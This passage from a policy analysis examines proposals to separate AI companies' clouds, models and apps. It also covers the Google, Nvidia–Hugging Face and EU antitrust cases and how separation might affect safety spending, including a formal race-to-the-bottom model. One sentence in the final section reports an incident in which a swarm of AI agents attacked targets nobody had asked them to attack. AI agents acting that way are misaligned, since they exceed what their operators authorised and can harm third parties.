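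Two proposals from members of Congress in 2026 go further than the Vanderbilt bill. In October Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, published a framework for a National AI Charter Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, and would have to renew it every ten years. They could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. They also couldn't run search engines or social networks, or hold shares in one another. Jayapal said on 1 December that AWS would have to sell either its cloud or its AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).

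These reports on Jayapal's framework don't mention an exemption for in-house compute, so the framework could reach Meta and the whole of Google. It also doesn't define "AI company," and its reach depends almost entirely on that definition. If designing a chip counts as owning infrastructure, OpenAI might have to give up its Jalapeño chip.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a draft Senate bill from Sen. Sanders's office, would require a different kind of separation. Every AI company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI would have 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else it does, and a public fund would get half its shares. Chips, AI data centres and large models all count as AI business, so one company could own all three. Google would have to separate Gemini from Search, and SpaceX would have to separate Grok from its rockets.

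| Proposal | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramzanali: cloud apart from AI and software | Sells its cloud rental business | No change | Sells any influential stake in a cloud company |
| AI Now Institute: models apart from other AI markets | Separates Gemini from its AI products | Separates its models from its AI products | Separates GPT from ChatGPT |
| Jayapal: infrastructure apart from AI systems | Chooses one, and leaves search | Chooses one, and leaves social media | May lose its chip |
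| Sen. Sanders's office: AI apart from other business | Separates AI from Search and Android | Separates AI from Facebook | Keeps its layers, but Microsoft may have to sell its shares |

The separation proposals would affect different companies. The first would not affect Meta, while the last two would make it give up either its social networks or its AI. Only the proposal to separate models from apps would affect OpenAI much.

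### A lighter rule: treat customers alike

Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality proposal of January 2026 would not restrict ownership. Their proposed text bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similar customers, a phrase from the 1934 law on telephones and radio. The ban covers price, speed, usage limits, reliability and which version of a model a customer can get. A developer could not favour its own apps, companies it has invested in or companies that have invested in the developer. Anthropic therefore couldn't give Amazon faster service than a similar customer just because Amazon owned its shares.

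The text would also ban a developer from making customers buy an unrelated product to get its model, charging them for switching to a competitor, or reserving scarce computing power for its partners. Nor could it use private information from a customer's app to build a competing one.

There are three main exceptions. A developer could refuse companies that a foreign adversary controls, or that appear on government sanctions or security lists. It could comply with court orders and other legal duties. It could also protect itself and others against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity.

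The text leaves a lot to judgement, as a recent dispute shows. OpenAI cut off Cursor partly because SpaceX might use answers from OpenAI's models to train Grok. The exceptions don't mention copying a model, so OpenAI would have to argue that copying was deceptive, or that a company owned by a rival wasn't "similarly situated" to other customers. If a court accepted the second argument, Anthropic could have used it to justify cutting off Windsurf, which is what the proposal is meant to prevent.

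To detect breaches, the model text relies on developers to publish their prices, discounts, reasons for refusing customers and rules on speed and priority. This would work well against an outright refusal or a secret discount that a customer later found out about, but badly against slow service. A coding start-up could time its own requests and Claude Code's, but it couldn't tell whether Claude Code was faster because Anthropic favoured it or because it was better software. The Federal Trade Commission learned that a cloud company had put a start-up at the back of the queue only because it had ordered companies to hand over internal documents. A duty to report actual response times for inside and outside customers would help a lot, but the model text doesn't include one.

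It also leaves open who would enforce the rule. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest several agencies, and say states and private companies could also sue. They would prefer Congress to act. A commission could try to write the rule under its existing powers, but companies would challenge it in court. Antitrust cases would deal with one developer at a time, and voluntary promises usually depend on political pressure.

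The text's definition of a foundation model is much too broad. It covers almost any AI component that turns inputs into outputs, so a small company selling a spam filter could have the same duties as OpenAI. A size threshold would fix that. A developer that keeps its best model for its own apps is harder to deal with, because the rule protects customers from unequal treatment and no one else buys that model. Like the cloud bill, the rule could reward companies for serving fewer outsiders.

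*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, proposes a related rule for distribution. Its AI AGENT Act would give AI agents, programs that act for a user, a right of secure access to certain large online platforms. An independent shopping agent could then compete with one the platform owned. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a register of trusted agents, making it harder for a platform to use security as an excuse to turn one away.

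### What critics say, and the replies

Besanson and other critics object that separation would lose efficiency. Ramzanali replies that a sale needn't hurt the owners. Amazon would get the value of AWS's shares, and AWS might attract customers who now avoid it because they compete with Amazon. Business commentators have argued for years that the big three would be worth more if they split up voluntarily. This reasonably answers the concern about shareholders, but it doesn't show that customers would pay less. None of the three has split, which is a little odd if the gains are so clear. Their managers may know that integration saves a lot of money, or they may prefer running bigger companies.

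Critics also worry about investment, because profits from one business could no longer pay for another. Khan sees that as a reason to separate them. An independent AWS would keep its profits and could go on building, but Amazon's AI team would lose its richest backer. CoreWeave shows that a company can raise money to build AI data centres without owning a search engine or a shop. But its investors included Nvidia and OpenAI, which both make models. The bill would let them keep their shares only if they had no influence and saw no sensitive information. Those conditions might have made them less willing to invest.

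The bill would also ban discounts for customers who promise to spend a certain amount, because these discounts are often secret and make it expensive to leave. This ban may be a bigger threat to investment. It could help small developers that can't get such discounts but raise costs for Anthropic, which relies on long-term deals.

The telephone regulators' trouble with data processing supports the critics' view that the lines are hard to draw, and AWS alone has more than 350 products. The bill would give a federal standards agency six months to publish a list of infrastructure and platform services, but the duty to separate wouldn't depend on the list. That prevents companies from stalling, though it could leave them only six months to sell after learning which services were covered. Ramzanali answers critics who call such laws too complex by pointing to his own draft. The draft shows that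 a workable definition of most of the cloud is possible, but its difficulties with marketplaces and SpaceX show that borderline cases need more work.

Critics add that separation could help China's integrated companies, such as Alibaba. Ramzanali argues instead that an uncompetitive cloud market puts America's lead in AI at risk. He also sees danger in relying on three providers, because failures involving them have grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. This is a good reason to want more cloud companies, but separation wouldn't create any by itself, and the same three clouds would have the same share of the market immediately after the sale.

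## What have courts and regulators done so far?

None of the separation proposals is law, so American courts and agencies must rely on the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914 when dealing with integrated AI companies. Under these laws, the government can most easily challenge a company that enters a layer by acquisition, and has the hardest time challenging one that builds the layer itself.

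### What the government has to prove

The Clayton Act forbids a purchase that may substantially lessen competition. When two rivals merge, a court will presume the merger is harmful if their combined market share is big enough. A vertical merger doesn't change any market shares, so the government has to show how the merged company would hurt its rivals and why that would be profitable.

In 2018, the Justice Department went to trial to stop AT&T, which sold pay television, from buying Time Warner, which owned CNN and HBO. It argued that AT&T would charge rival television companies more for Time Warner's channels by threatening to withhold them. But Time Warner had offered to arbitrate disputes with those rivals for seven years, with no blackouts during a dispute. The government lost at trial and again on appeal.

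The FTC did better against Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA. Illumina bought Grail, which makes a blood test for cancer and, like its competitors, needs those machines. In 2023 an appeals court accepted that Illumina could harm Grail's competitors, but ordered the FTC to reconsider Illumina's promise to supply those competitors on equal terms. Illumina then divested Grail, but the ruling shows that a promise of neutrality can help a company in court, particularly if its customers can enforce it.

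The rules on refusing to supply a rival are much more generous to monopolists, who can usually choose their customers. The main exception is a 1985 case about a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen. It stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and wouldn't sell him its own lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court later described that case as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Lower courts usually want proof that a monopolist ended a profitable arrangement, and gave up money in the short run, to weaken a competitor.

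Windsurf and Cursor would probably both lose under this test. Anthropic and OpenAI ended profitable arrangements, but neither had a monopoly on AI models, and other developers were willing to replace them. Each could also give a reason other than harming a competitor, such as scarce computing power or fear of being copied.

A judge who finds that a company has broken the Sherman Act still has to choose a remedy. Crandall found that courts have rarely broken up a single company unless it gained its power through mergers or conspiracy. In 2001 an appeals court threw out an order to split Microsoft in two, saying that breaking up a company that had grown as a single business required stronger proof that its illegal conduct had caused its monopoly.

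| How a company gains a hold on another layer | What the government has to show | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a company | The deal may substantially lessen competition | Nvidia and Hugging Face |
| Signs exclusive contracts | The contracts shut rivals out of a large part of the market | Default deals for chatbots on phones |
| Refuses to supply a rival | Monopoly power, and usually a sacrifice of profit to weaken the rival | OpenAI and Cursor |
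| Builds the layer itself | Monopoly power, and some other illegal conduct | Google's AI chips |

Forcing Google to sell its AI chips and data centres would be hard. Google built them itself, so there was no merger to review, and growing by making better products doesn't violate the Sherman Act. Even if Google broke the law in some other way, a judge would need strong proof before ordering it to sell something it had built. This gives companies a reason to build their own technology rather than buy other companies. They can also hire a start-up's leaders and license its technology, as Google did with Windsurf, which may attract less scrutiny than buying the company.

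### Google keeps Chrome

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search. Google had paid phone makers, mobile networks and browser companies to make it their default search engine, spending more than $26 billion in 2021. The Justice Department and a group of states asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop nearly all payments for search placement, and perhaps sell Android later. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected all three requests.

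The government argued that Google should have to sell Chrome because about 20% of American searches go through the browser's default setting. Mehta accepted that a court can sometimes order a company to sell something it acquired lawfully, citing the Supreme Court's 1948 Paramount ruling. But Google had built Chrome itself and hadn't used it to impose the illegal contracts. It also owed much of its success to having the best search engine, so he couldn't find that its illegal conduct explained enough of its dominance to justify a sale.

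He also had practical doubts about a sale of Chrome. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and the browser relies on Google's systems for sign-in, security and updates. He thought a new owner might end up with a much worse product. The government's own economist expected a sale to move only about 7% of the market to Google's rivals.

The same economist thought a payment ban could move up to 31%, but Mehta found her estimate speculative. He worried that phone makers would keep Google as the default anyway because their customers like it. Google would then save the money it pays them, including an estimated $20 billion a year to Apple, and its rivals would gain nothing. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, feared that losing the payments could put the browser out of business.

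Mehta ordered changes to the way Google distributes its AI. For six years, it can't sign exclusive deals for its Gemini app. It can't make a phone maker install Gemini in order to get Google's app store, or pay for a place on a phone on condition that Gemini stays there for more than a year. It also can't stop a phone maker from offering ChatGPT. Google can still pay to have Gemini placed prominently.

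Google also has to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and sell them search results. Mehta widened the definition of a competitor to include AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. Chatbots use search results to find current facts, and Google had earlier declined OpenAI's request for a partnership to supply them. Mehta's order shows that a court can make a monopolist supply its rivals as a remedy for other illegal conduct, even if refusing to supply them might have been legal on its own.

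### How AI changed the search case

Mehta included AI in his order because he thought Google could use its power in search to win the market for chatbots. But competition in AI made him more cautious. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT handled about 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini about 140 million. AI companies were raising enormous sums, which gave him "hope" that Google wouldn't simply outbid them for placement on phones. He said he could reconsider banning payments if competition didn't recover.

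Some of Judge Mehta's findings point the other way. He found that Google's AI summaries had increased the number of searches by 1.5 to 2%, and that Microsoft's Bing had not won any new default deals by adding AI. He concluded that AI had not yet fundamentally changed the search market.

For integrated AI companies, the most important part of Judge Mehta's ruling on Google is his treatment of self-preferencing. The government wanted to stop Google from using Android and Chrome to favour Gemini. Mehta refused to order this, partly because nobody had proved that such favouritism was illegal, and partly because competitors such as Meta and Microsoft also build their assistants into their own products. He thought it would be unfair to forbid only Google from doing this. That is a good argument against restricting one company, but it doesn't settle whether a rule for all of them would be harmful.

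He also refused to make Google report its smaller AI deals in advance, since the case hadn't involved an illegal purchase. In 2025 companies generally had to report only deals worth at least $126.4 million.

### Google keeps its advertising business

The advertising case against Google looks more like a dispute over the AI stack, because the company owns several stages of the same business. When someone opens a web page, an ad server chooses which advertisement to show, often after an auction on an ad exchange. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and an exchange, AdX, as well as the tools many advertisers use to bid. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and exchanges and tied DFP and AdX together.

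The government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that decides DFP's final auction, and perhaps sell the rest of DFP later. Brinkema rejected all three on 2 September 2026, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). Her reasons became public two weeks later. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reported that she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed."

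*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) gives a critical account of Judge Brinkema's reasons. Brinkema thought a break-up would be too complicated and that rules on conduct could do the same job. She agreed with Google that courts don't order sales in tying cases, and she criticised the government for not finding a buyer. She also thought AI could threaten the growth of advertising on ordinary websites, but accepted that it had affected advertising less than search.

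DFP must now work with other exchanges the same way it works with AdX, and share live auction data with them. Google's main tool for buying advertisements can't steer bids towards AdX unless this serves the advertiser's goals. For six years, less time than the government wanted, a monitor and a technical committee will check that Google complies. Brinkema rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation.

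These duties are close to the neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan propose for AI, so they should be useful evidence of whether such rules work. Google's earlier record is discouraging. In 2017 it changed how it displayed shopping results after the European Commission found it was favouring its own service. In July 2026 a Stockholm court ordered it to pay damages to Klarna, a Swedish payments company, because those changes had never ended the abuse.

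### Who is to blame for the missing break-ups?

Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, said the judges in the Google antitrust cases "chickened out" in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* He still counts the cases as a huge victory because he thinks they kept Google from making other disruptive takeovers during them.

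Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, mostly blames the enforcers. He argues that they concentrated on proving that Google broke the law and didn't hire enough engineers to show how to divide it. When Google said that separating its systems was next to impossible, the judges heard no good answer. He also points out that Google advertises Gemini as very good at rewriting code, so it is odd that dividing the advertising systems should take so long. Lynn agrees that the Justice Department explained this badly.

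Kshirsagar's account fits the advertising case fairly well. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported that the government had little to say at closing arguments when Brinkema asked whether a sale could go ahead during an appeal. Google said in its brief that the government's technical expert had admitted Google's engineers knew the products better than he did. But the government had some useful engineering evidence, because Google's internal documents showed that the company had studied shutting AdX down and publishing the auction code.

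Better engineering evidence probably wouldn't have saved the Chrome proposal. Mehta had to follow the 2001 Microsoft ruling, and he thought the proof that Google's illegal conduct had caused its dominance was too weak. Lynn's charge is stronger against Brinkema, whose court in Virginia isn't bound by that ruling. In her case, the government quoted another 1948 Supreme Court decision, about the Schine cinema chain, in which the Court called a forced sale an essential part of the remedy. She could have followed that decision, though her worries about the buyer and the appeal would have remained.

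Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failed attempts by American agencies to break up big technology companies, with monopoly trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. One was the FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, in which a judge ruled in 2025 that the FTC hadn't proved Meta still had a monopoly.

Both sides have appealed in the Google search case and asked the court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026, as Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported. The enforcers want to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants to overturn the whole verdict, and is also appealing in the advertising case.

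### Nvidia wants to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing open models, hosts more than 3 million of them and is used by 18 million developers. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for up to $12.9 billion, with $11.9 billion for Hugging Face's shareholders and as much as $1 billion to keep its staff (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

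The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes a related worry that Nvidia could use CUDA, the software for programming its chips, to tie developers who use Hugging Face to those chips. Nvidia could do this without removing any models from the site. If the site's tools worked best on Nvidia's chips and support for other chips arrived a few months late, many developers would choose Nvidia to save trouble.

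Hugging Face's revenue is about $150 million a year, so Nvidia is paying roughly eighty times that. Nvidia could afford to lose some of this revenue if it sold more chips as a result. That doesn't prove it plans to shut out rivals, because it also gains when more people run open models on any cloud that uses its chips. Driving developers away would reduce that gain, and they could copy most open models to another site, though it would be much harder to rebuild the community of people who test, adapt and discuss them.

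Nvidia promises to keep the site open and to keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. This public promise is weaker than the arbitration Time Warner offered, because a developer who got worse service would have no obvious way to enforce it. The Justice Department could ask for a binding version, with a monitor, as a condition of allowing the deal, but that would be as hard to enforce as any other neutrality rule.

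The inquiry is part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, cites a Reuters report that officials have also looked at Nvidia's purchases of two software companies, SchedMD and Run:ai, and at a deal with Groq, a chip start-up. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired some of its engineers instead of buying the company. Officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. By 29 October the department hadn't made a "second request," the formal demand for documents that delays a merger.

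### The reported investigation of Arm

Arm licenses its basic processor designs to other companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which use them in data-centre chips. Bologa describes a reported FTC investigation into whether Arm is using its control of these designs to compete in data-centre chips itself. If Arm did compete there, its customers would depend on a competitor, much as Anthropic depends on Google.

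In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm for about $40 billion, because Nvidia could have used Arm's designs against rivals that were Arm's customers. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. If Arm becomes a chip maker by expanding its own business, the FTC can't use merger law. It would have to prove that Arm is a monopolist and has done something illegal.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

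The EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in yearly turnover in the EU, and Hugging Face earns less than that worldwide. Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate anyway. They fear that Europe would become less dependent on a few model developers but more dependent on Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among AI chips, also fell below the threshold, but Italy referred it to the European Commission, which approved it in December 2024. Nvidia went to court to argue that the Commission had no right to review the purchase. The ruling, due on 16 December 2026, may decide whether the Commission can review deals below the threshold when a country refers them. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review Hugging Face the same way.

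The European Commission has been more willing than American judges to consider breaking up Google's advertising business. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion and told it to stop favouring its own services. It doubted that conduct rules would be enough, because Google had repeatedly changed its practices in ways that hid its conduct. Google offered changes to its products instead of a sale, and in January 2026 it asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

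In November 2025 the Commission also began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that gives the largest platforms extra duties. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that the two companies dominated the British cloud market, and recommended considering special rules for both. The authority has been less able to act on partnerships. By March 2025 it had decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, didn't qualify for review as mergers.

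Europe's clearest dispute over AI distribution concerns WhatsApp. Meta announced that from January 2026, companies whose main product was a chatbot could no longer offer it through WhatsApp's service for businesses, while Meta's own assistant would stay in the app. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. Under US law, a chatbot company with the same complaint would probably have to prove that Meta had a monopoly and that this was one of the rare cases in which refusing to deal with a rival is illegal.

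## Would separation raise or lower spending on safety?

The American rulings on Google were about competition, and nobody in those cases had to show whether a divided company would build safer AI. Separation could affect safety by changing how much money developers have for testing and research, and how much they lose by spending longer on that work.

### Who would have less money?

Safety work uses the same researchers and chips as product work. A developer that is short of cash may cut it first, because customers notice a missing feature sooner than a missing test. A company with a profitable search engine faces that choice less often. It also has more to lose, since a disaster caused by Gemini could drive away Google's search, phone and cloud customers too. A small developer can't lose more than it has, so it may take bigger risks when it is close to bankruptcy. This is probably the best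 safety argument for integration.

The argument against integration starts from the same profits. A company whose assistant is the default on every phone will keep most of its users after a mistake, so it has less commercial reason to prevent one. Extra money also does little to raise safety spending at a developer that can already borrow. Suppose a test costs $1 million and should save the developer $3 million in lost customers. Any solvent developer would run it, whoever owns the data centre. If the test would instead save the public $3 million and the developer nothing, no developer has a commercial reason to run it. Managers with a rich parent company can pay for such a test if they care about public safety, but the parent's money gives them no more reason to care.

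OpenAI's history shows that a large budget doesn't guarantee spending on safety. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never got close to that share, and by then OpenAI had disbanded the team.

How much money developers would lose depends on which businesses are separated. Ramzanali's bill would leave Google with Search and take nothing from Anthropic, so neither would have an obvious reason to spend less on safety. Jayapal's framework would separate Google's AI from search and Meta's from social networks, leaving those developers dependent on customers and investors, as Anthropic is now. The concern that separation would leave developers short of money therefore applies much more to her proposal than to his.

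### A race between two teams

The other worry is that separation would help more companies reach the frontier and so make them all hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this worry.

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

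A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill counts compared with skipping precautions, so when μ is large, skipping them rarely changes who wins.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own skill or its rival's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, either one can gain by dropping to 0.79. Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.8 on average and a loss is worth nothing, so this adds about 0.008 to its expected payoff. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, which subtracts 0.005 and leaves a net gain of about 0.003.

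The other team works this out too, and both keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5. At that level, the gain and the loss from another small cut are both 0.005, so neither goes further. A disaster then happens half the time, and each team's average result is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe.

The n teams settle on a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ = 1.

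| Teams | e = 1 | e = 0.8 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 58% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% | 60% |

Adding teams weakens each team's incentive to invest in safety because each is less likely to win. A small cut in safety still raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount, but the extra danger matters to that team only if it wins, which happens a fifth of the time in a race of five.

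Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more. If each of the two teams knows its own skill but not its rival's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it. In this version, adding teams can lower the risk if skill matters enough. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks, and five teams are seldom all weak.

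### What separation would do to the race

Separating the cloud from models could change all three numbers. If independent cloud companies rented to anyone who could pay, there would probably be more teams. The teams would also be more evenly matched, because no developer could get far ahead by keeping the best chips for itself. In the model, closer matching works like a smaller μ, because skipping a test can decide who wins a close race.

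Rules against shareholdings could raise enmity (e). Google gains when Anthropic does well, so it should mind losing to Anthropic less than losing to OpenAI. If shareholdings lowered enmity between two teams from 1 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 38%, and forcing the teams to sell their shares would raise it again. The real effect is smaller because Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google, so Google's shareholding does not reduce Anthropic's reason to hurry.

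However, the model assumes one race with one winner, while AI companies release new systems every few months. It also leaves out inspections, lawsuits and customers who might leave. It doesn't include money, so it can't be used to test whether profits pay for safety.

The chance of disaster falls sharply if the team that causes one also loses half the value of the prize, through lawsuits or lost customers. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the same kind of calculation gives a 17% chance of disaster, down from 50%. With three teams it is 33%, still lower than for two teams that face no penalty. So making developers pay for accidents could improve safety more than keeping their number small. But a penalty only works on a company that can pay it, which again favours big, rich companies unless the law makes small ones buy insurance.

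The Trump administration has mostly welcomed the race. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March that "we're blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs," according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He was pleased that a different one seemed to take the lead every week. Such a close race is good for customers, but it is also the most dangerous kind in the model.

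### Do integrated developers behave better?

Seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic led in five of the six areas (Krishan, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026). Anthropic rents most of its compute. But the reviewers thought the whole industry was failing to deal with "existential" threats (AFP, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, 2026). Leading companies had also backed away from some of their earlier safety commitments (Here & Now, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026).

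The overall grades from the summer 2025 edition allow a rough comparison. The last column shows whether a company owned both large data centres and a product with a big existing audience, such as a search engine or social network.

| Company | Overall grade, summer 2025 | Owned both? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | No |
| OpenAI | C | No |
| Google DeepMind | C− | Yes |
| xAI | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | Yes |
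| Zhipu AI | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |

Among the five American companies, the two less integrated ones ranked highest. If integration made no difference, that would still happen by chance one time in ten. The two Chinese companies are also less integrated, but they ranked sixth and seventh of the seven companies. Including them removes the pattern, since both groups then have an average rank of fourth.

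Seven or nine companies are too few to settle the question, and they differ in too many other ways. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and the company still uses its reputation for safety to recruit. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he asks new staff to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Google and Amazon also paid for some of Anthropic's growth, so integrated companies have helped fund the safety work of the highest-scoring developer.

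The index grades policies and conduct, so it doesn't measure spending either. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic, for example, for "questionable military engagements". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer, because it covers how the company divides its compute. Comparing companies would require Google, Meta and OpenAI to count in the same way. This would be hard, because research that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, so a company could count it as either safety or product work.

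A developer's speed is easier to observe, but the evidence on Anthropic is mixed. In November, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed some training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) described a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Both can be true, because a company can delay some training and still speed up overall.

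### Nuclear plants and railways

Other industries provide a better test, because regulators there have counted accidents for decades. American electricity companies used to own the power stations and the wires and sell the power to customers. After many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies, which sold the power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety.

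Catherine Hausman, an economist at the University of Michigan, tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She used the method that Gil applied to cinemas, comparing the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same years at reactors they kept. Her measures included unplanned events that could have led to an accident and workers' radiation exposure. Safety didn't get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

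The likely reason is that the new owners lost money whenever a reactor stopped. Regulated utilities could pass most of their costs on to customers, so outages cost them less. Good maintenance makes a reactor both safer and more profitable. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who studied the same period, linked the sales and the mergers that followed to a 10% rise in operating performance, mainly from fewer and shorter shutdowns.

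AI companies don't always have that incentive. A company may lose customers if its model crashes, but keep them if the model helps somebody plan a cyberattack, because the model still works for everyone else. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also kept its own inspectors at every plant, whoever owned it, while Anthropic has only recently begun working with outside evaluators inside the company. The sales often put several reactors under one experienced operator, which may have helped safety as much as the change in ownership did. Hausman's result is good evidence that separation needn't harm safety when the regulator is strong, but much weaker evidence about what happens without a strong regulator.

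Britain split up its railways in the mid-1990s. A company called Railtrack got the track and signals, about 25 companies ran the passenger trains, and contractors did the maintenance. Crashes killed seven people at Southall in 1997, 31 at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 and four at Hatfield in 2000. At Hatfield a cracked rail broke under an express train. Railtrack owned the rail and a contractor maintained it. People at both knew it needed replacing, but nobody had replaced it. Critics such as the journalist Christian Wolmar blamed the break-up.

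Andrew Evans, a specialist in transport risk, compared accident figures after the break-up with the long downward trend under British Rail, the old state company. His *Rail Safety and Rail Privatisation in Britain* (2007) found no evidence that the railway had become more dangerous. The critics could still be right about Hatfield, because a railway can become safer overall and still have a new kind of accident, in which one company sees a danger and another has to fix it. In 2002 Network Rail, a not-for-profit company, replaced Railtrack. It later took maintenance back from the contractors, but other companies still ran the trains.

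This problem would be small in AI if the law separated only the cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic already run their models on other companies' machines and have had to agree on who protects what. Separating models from apps would be more like Hatfield. The app company would often notice misuse first, but only the developer could retrain the model to prevent it.

### Asking permission to slow down

Both teams in the race would do better if they agreed to stay safe, but a team that did so alone would be at too great a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described real developers as being in a similar position in July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international system that could slow development.

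In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves. Finally, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two would make it much less likely that something would go seriously wrong.

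Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Anthropic had committed itself to the first step and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match it. The second step is legally difficult because agreements among competitors to hold back their products are the kind antitrust law treats most harshly. The film studios lost their cinemas for acting together. Amodei therefore wanted an antitrust exemption.

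Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He argued that regulations would keep newcomers out and an exemption would then let the established companies stop competing with each other (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

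Some critics of the big companies agreed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse, though they also proposed a way to organise safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a race for market share is dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. A slowdown would help the leader because its rivals would have less chance to catch up.

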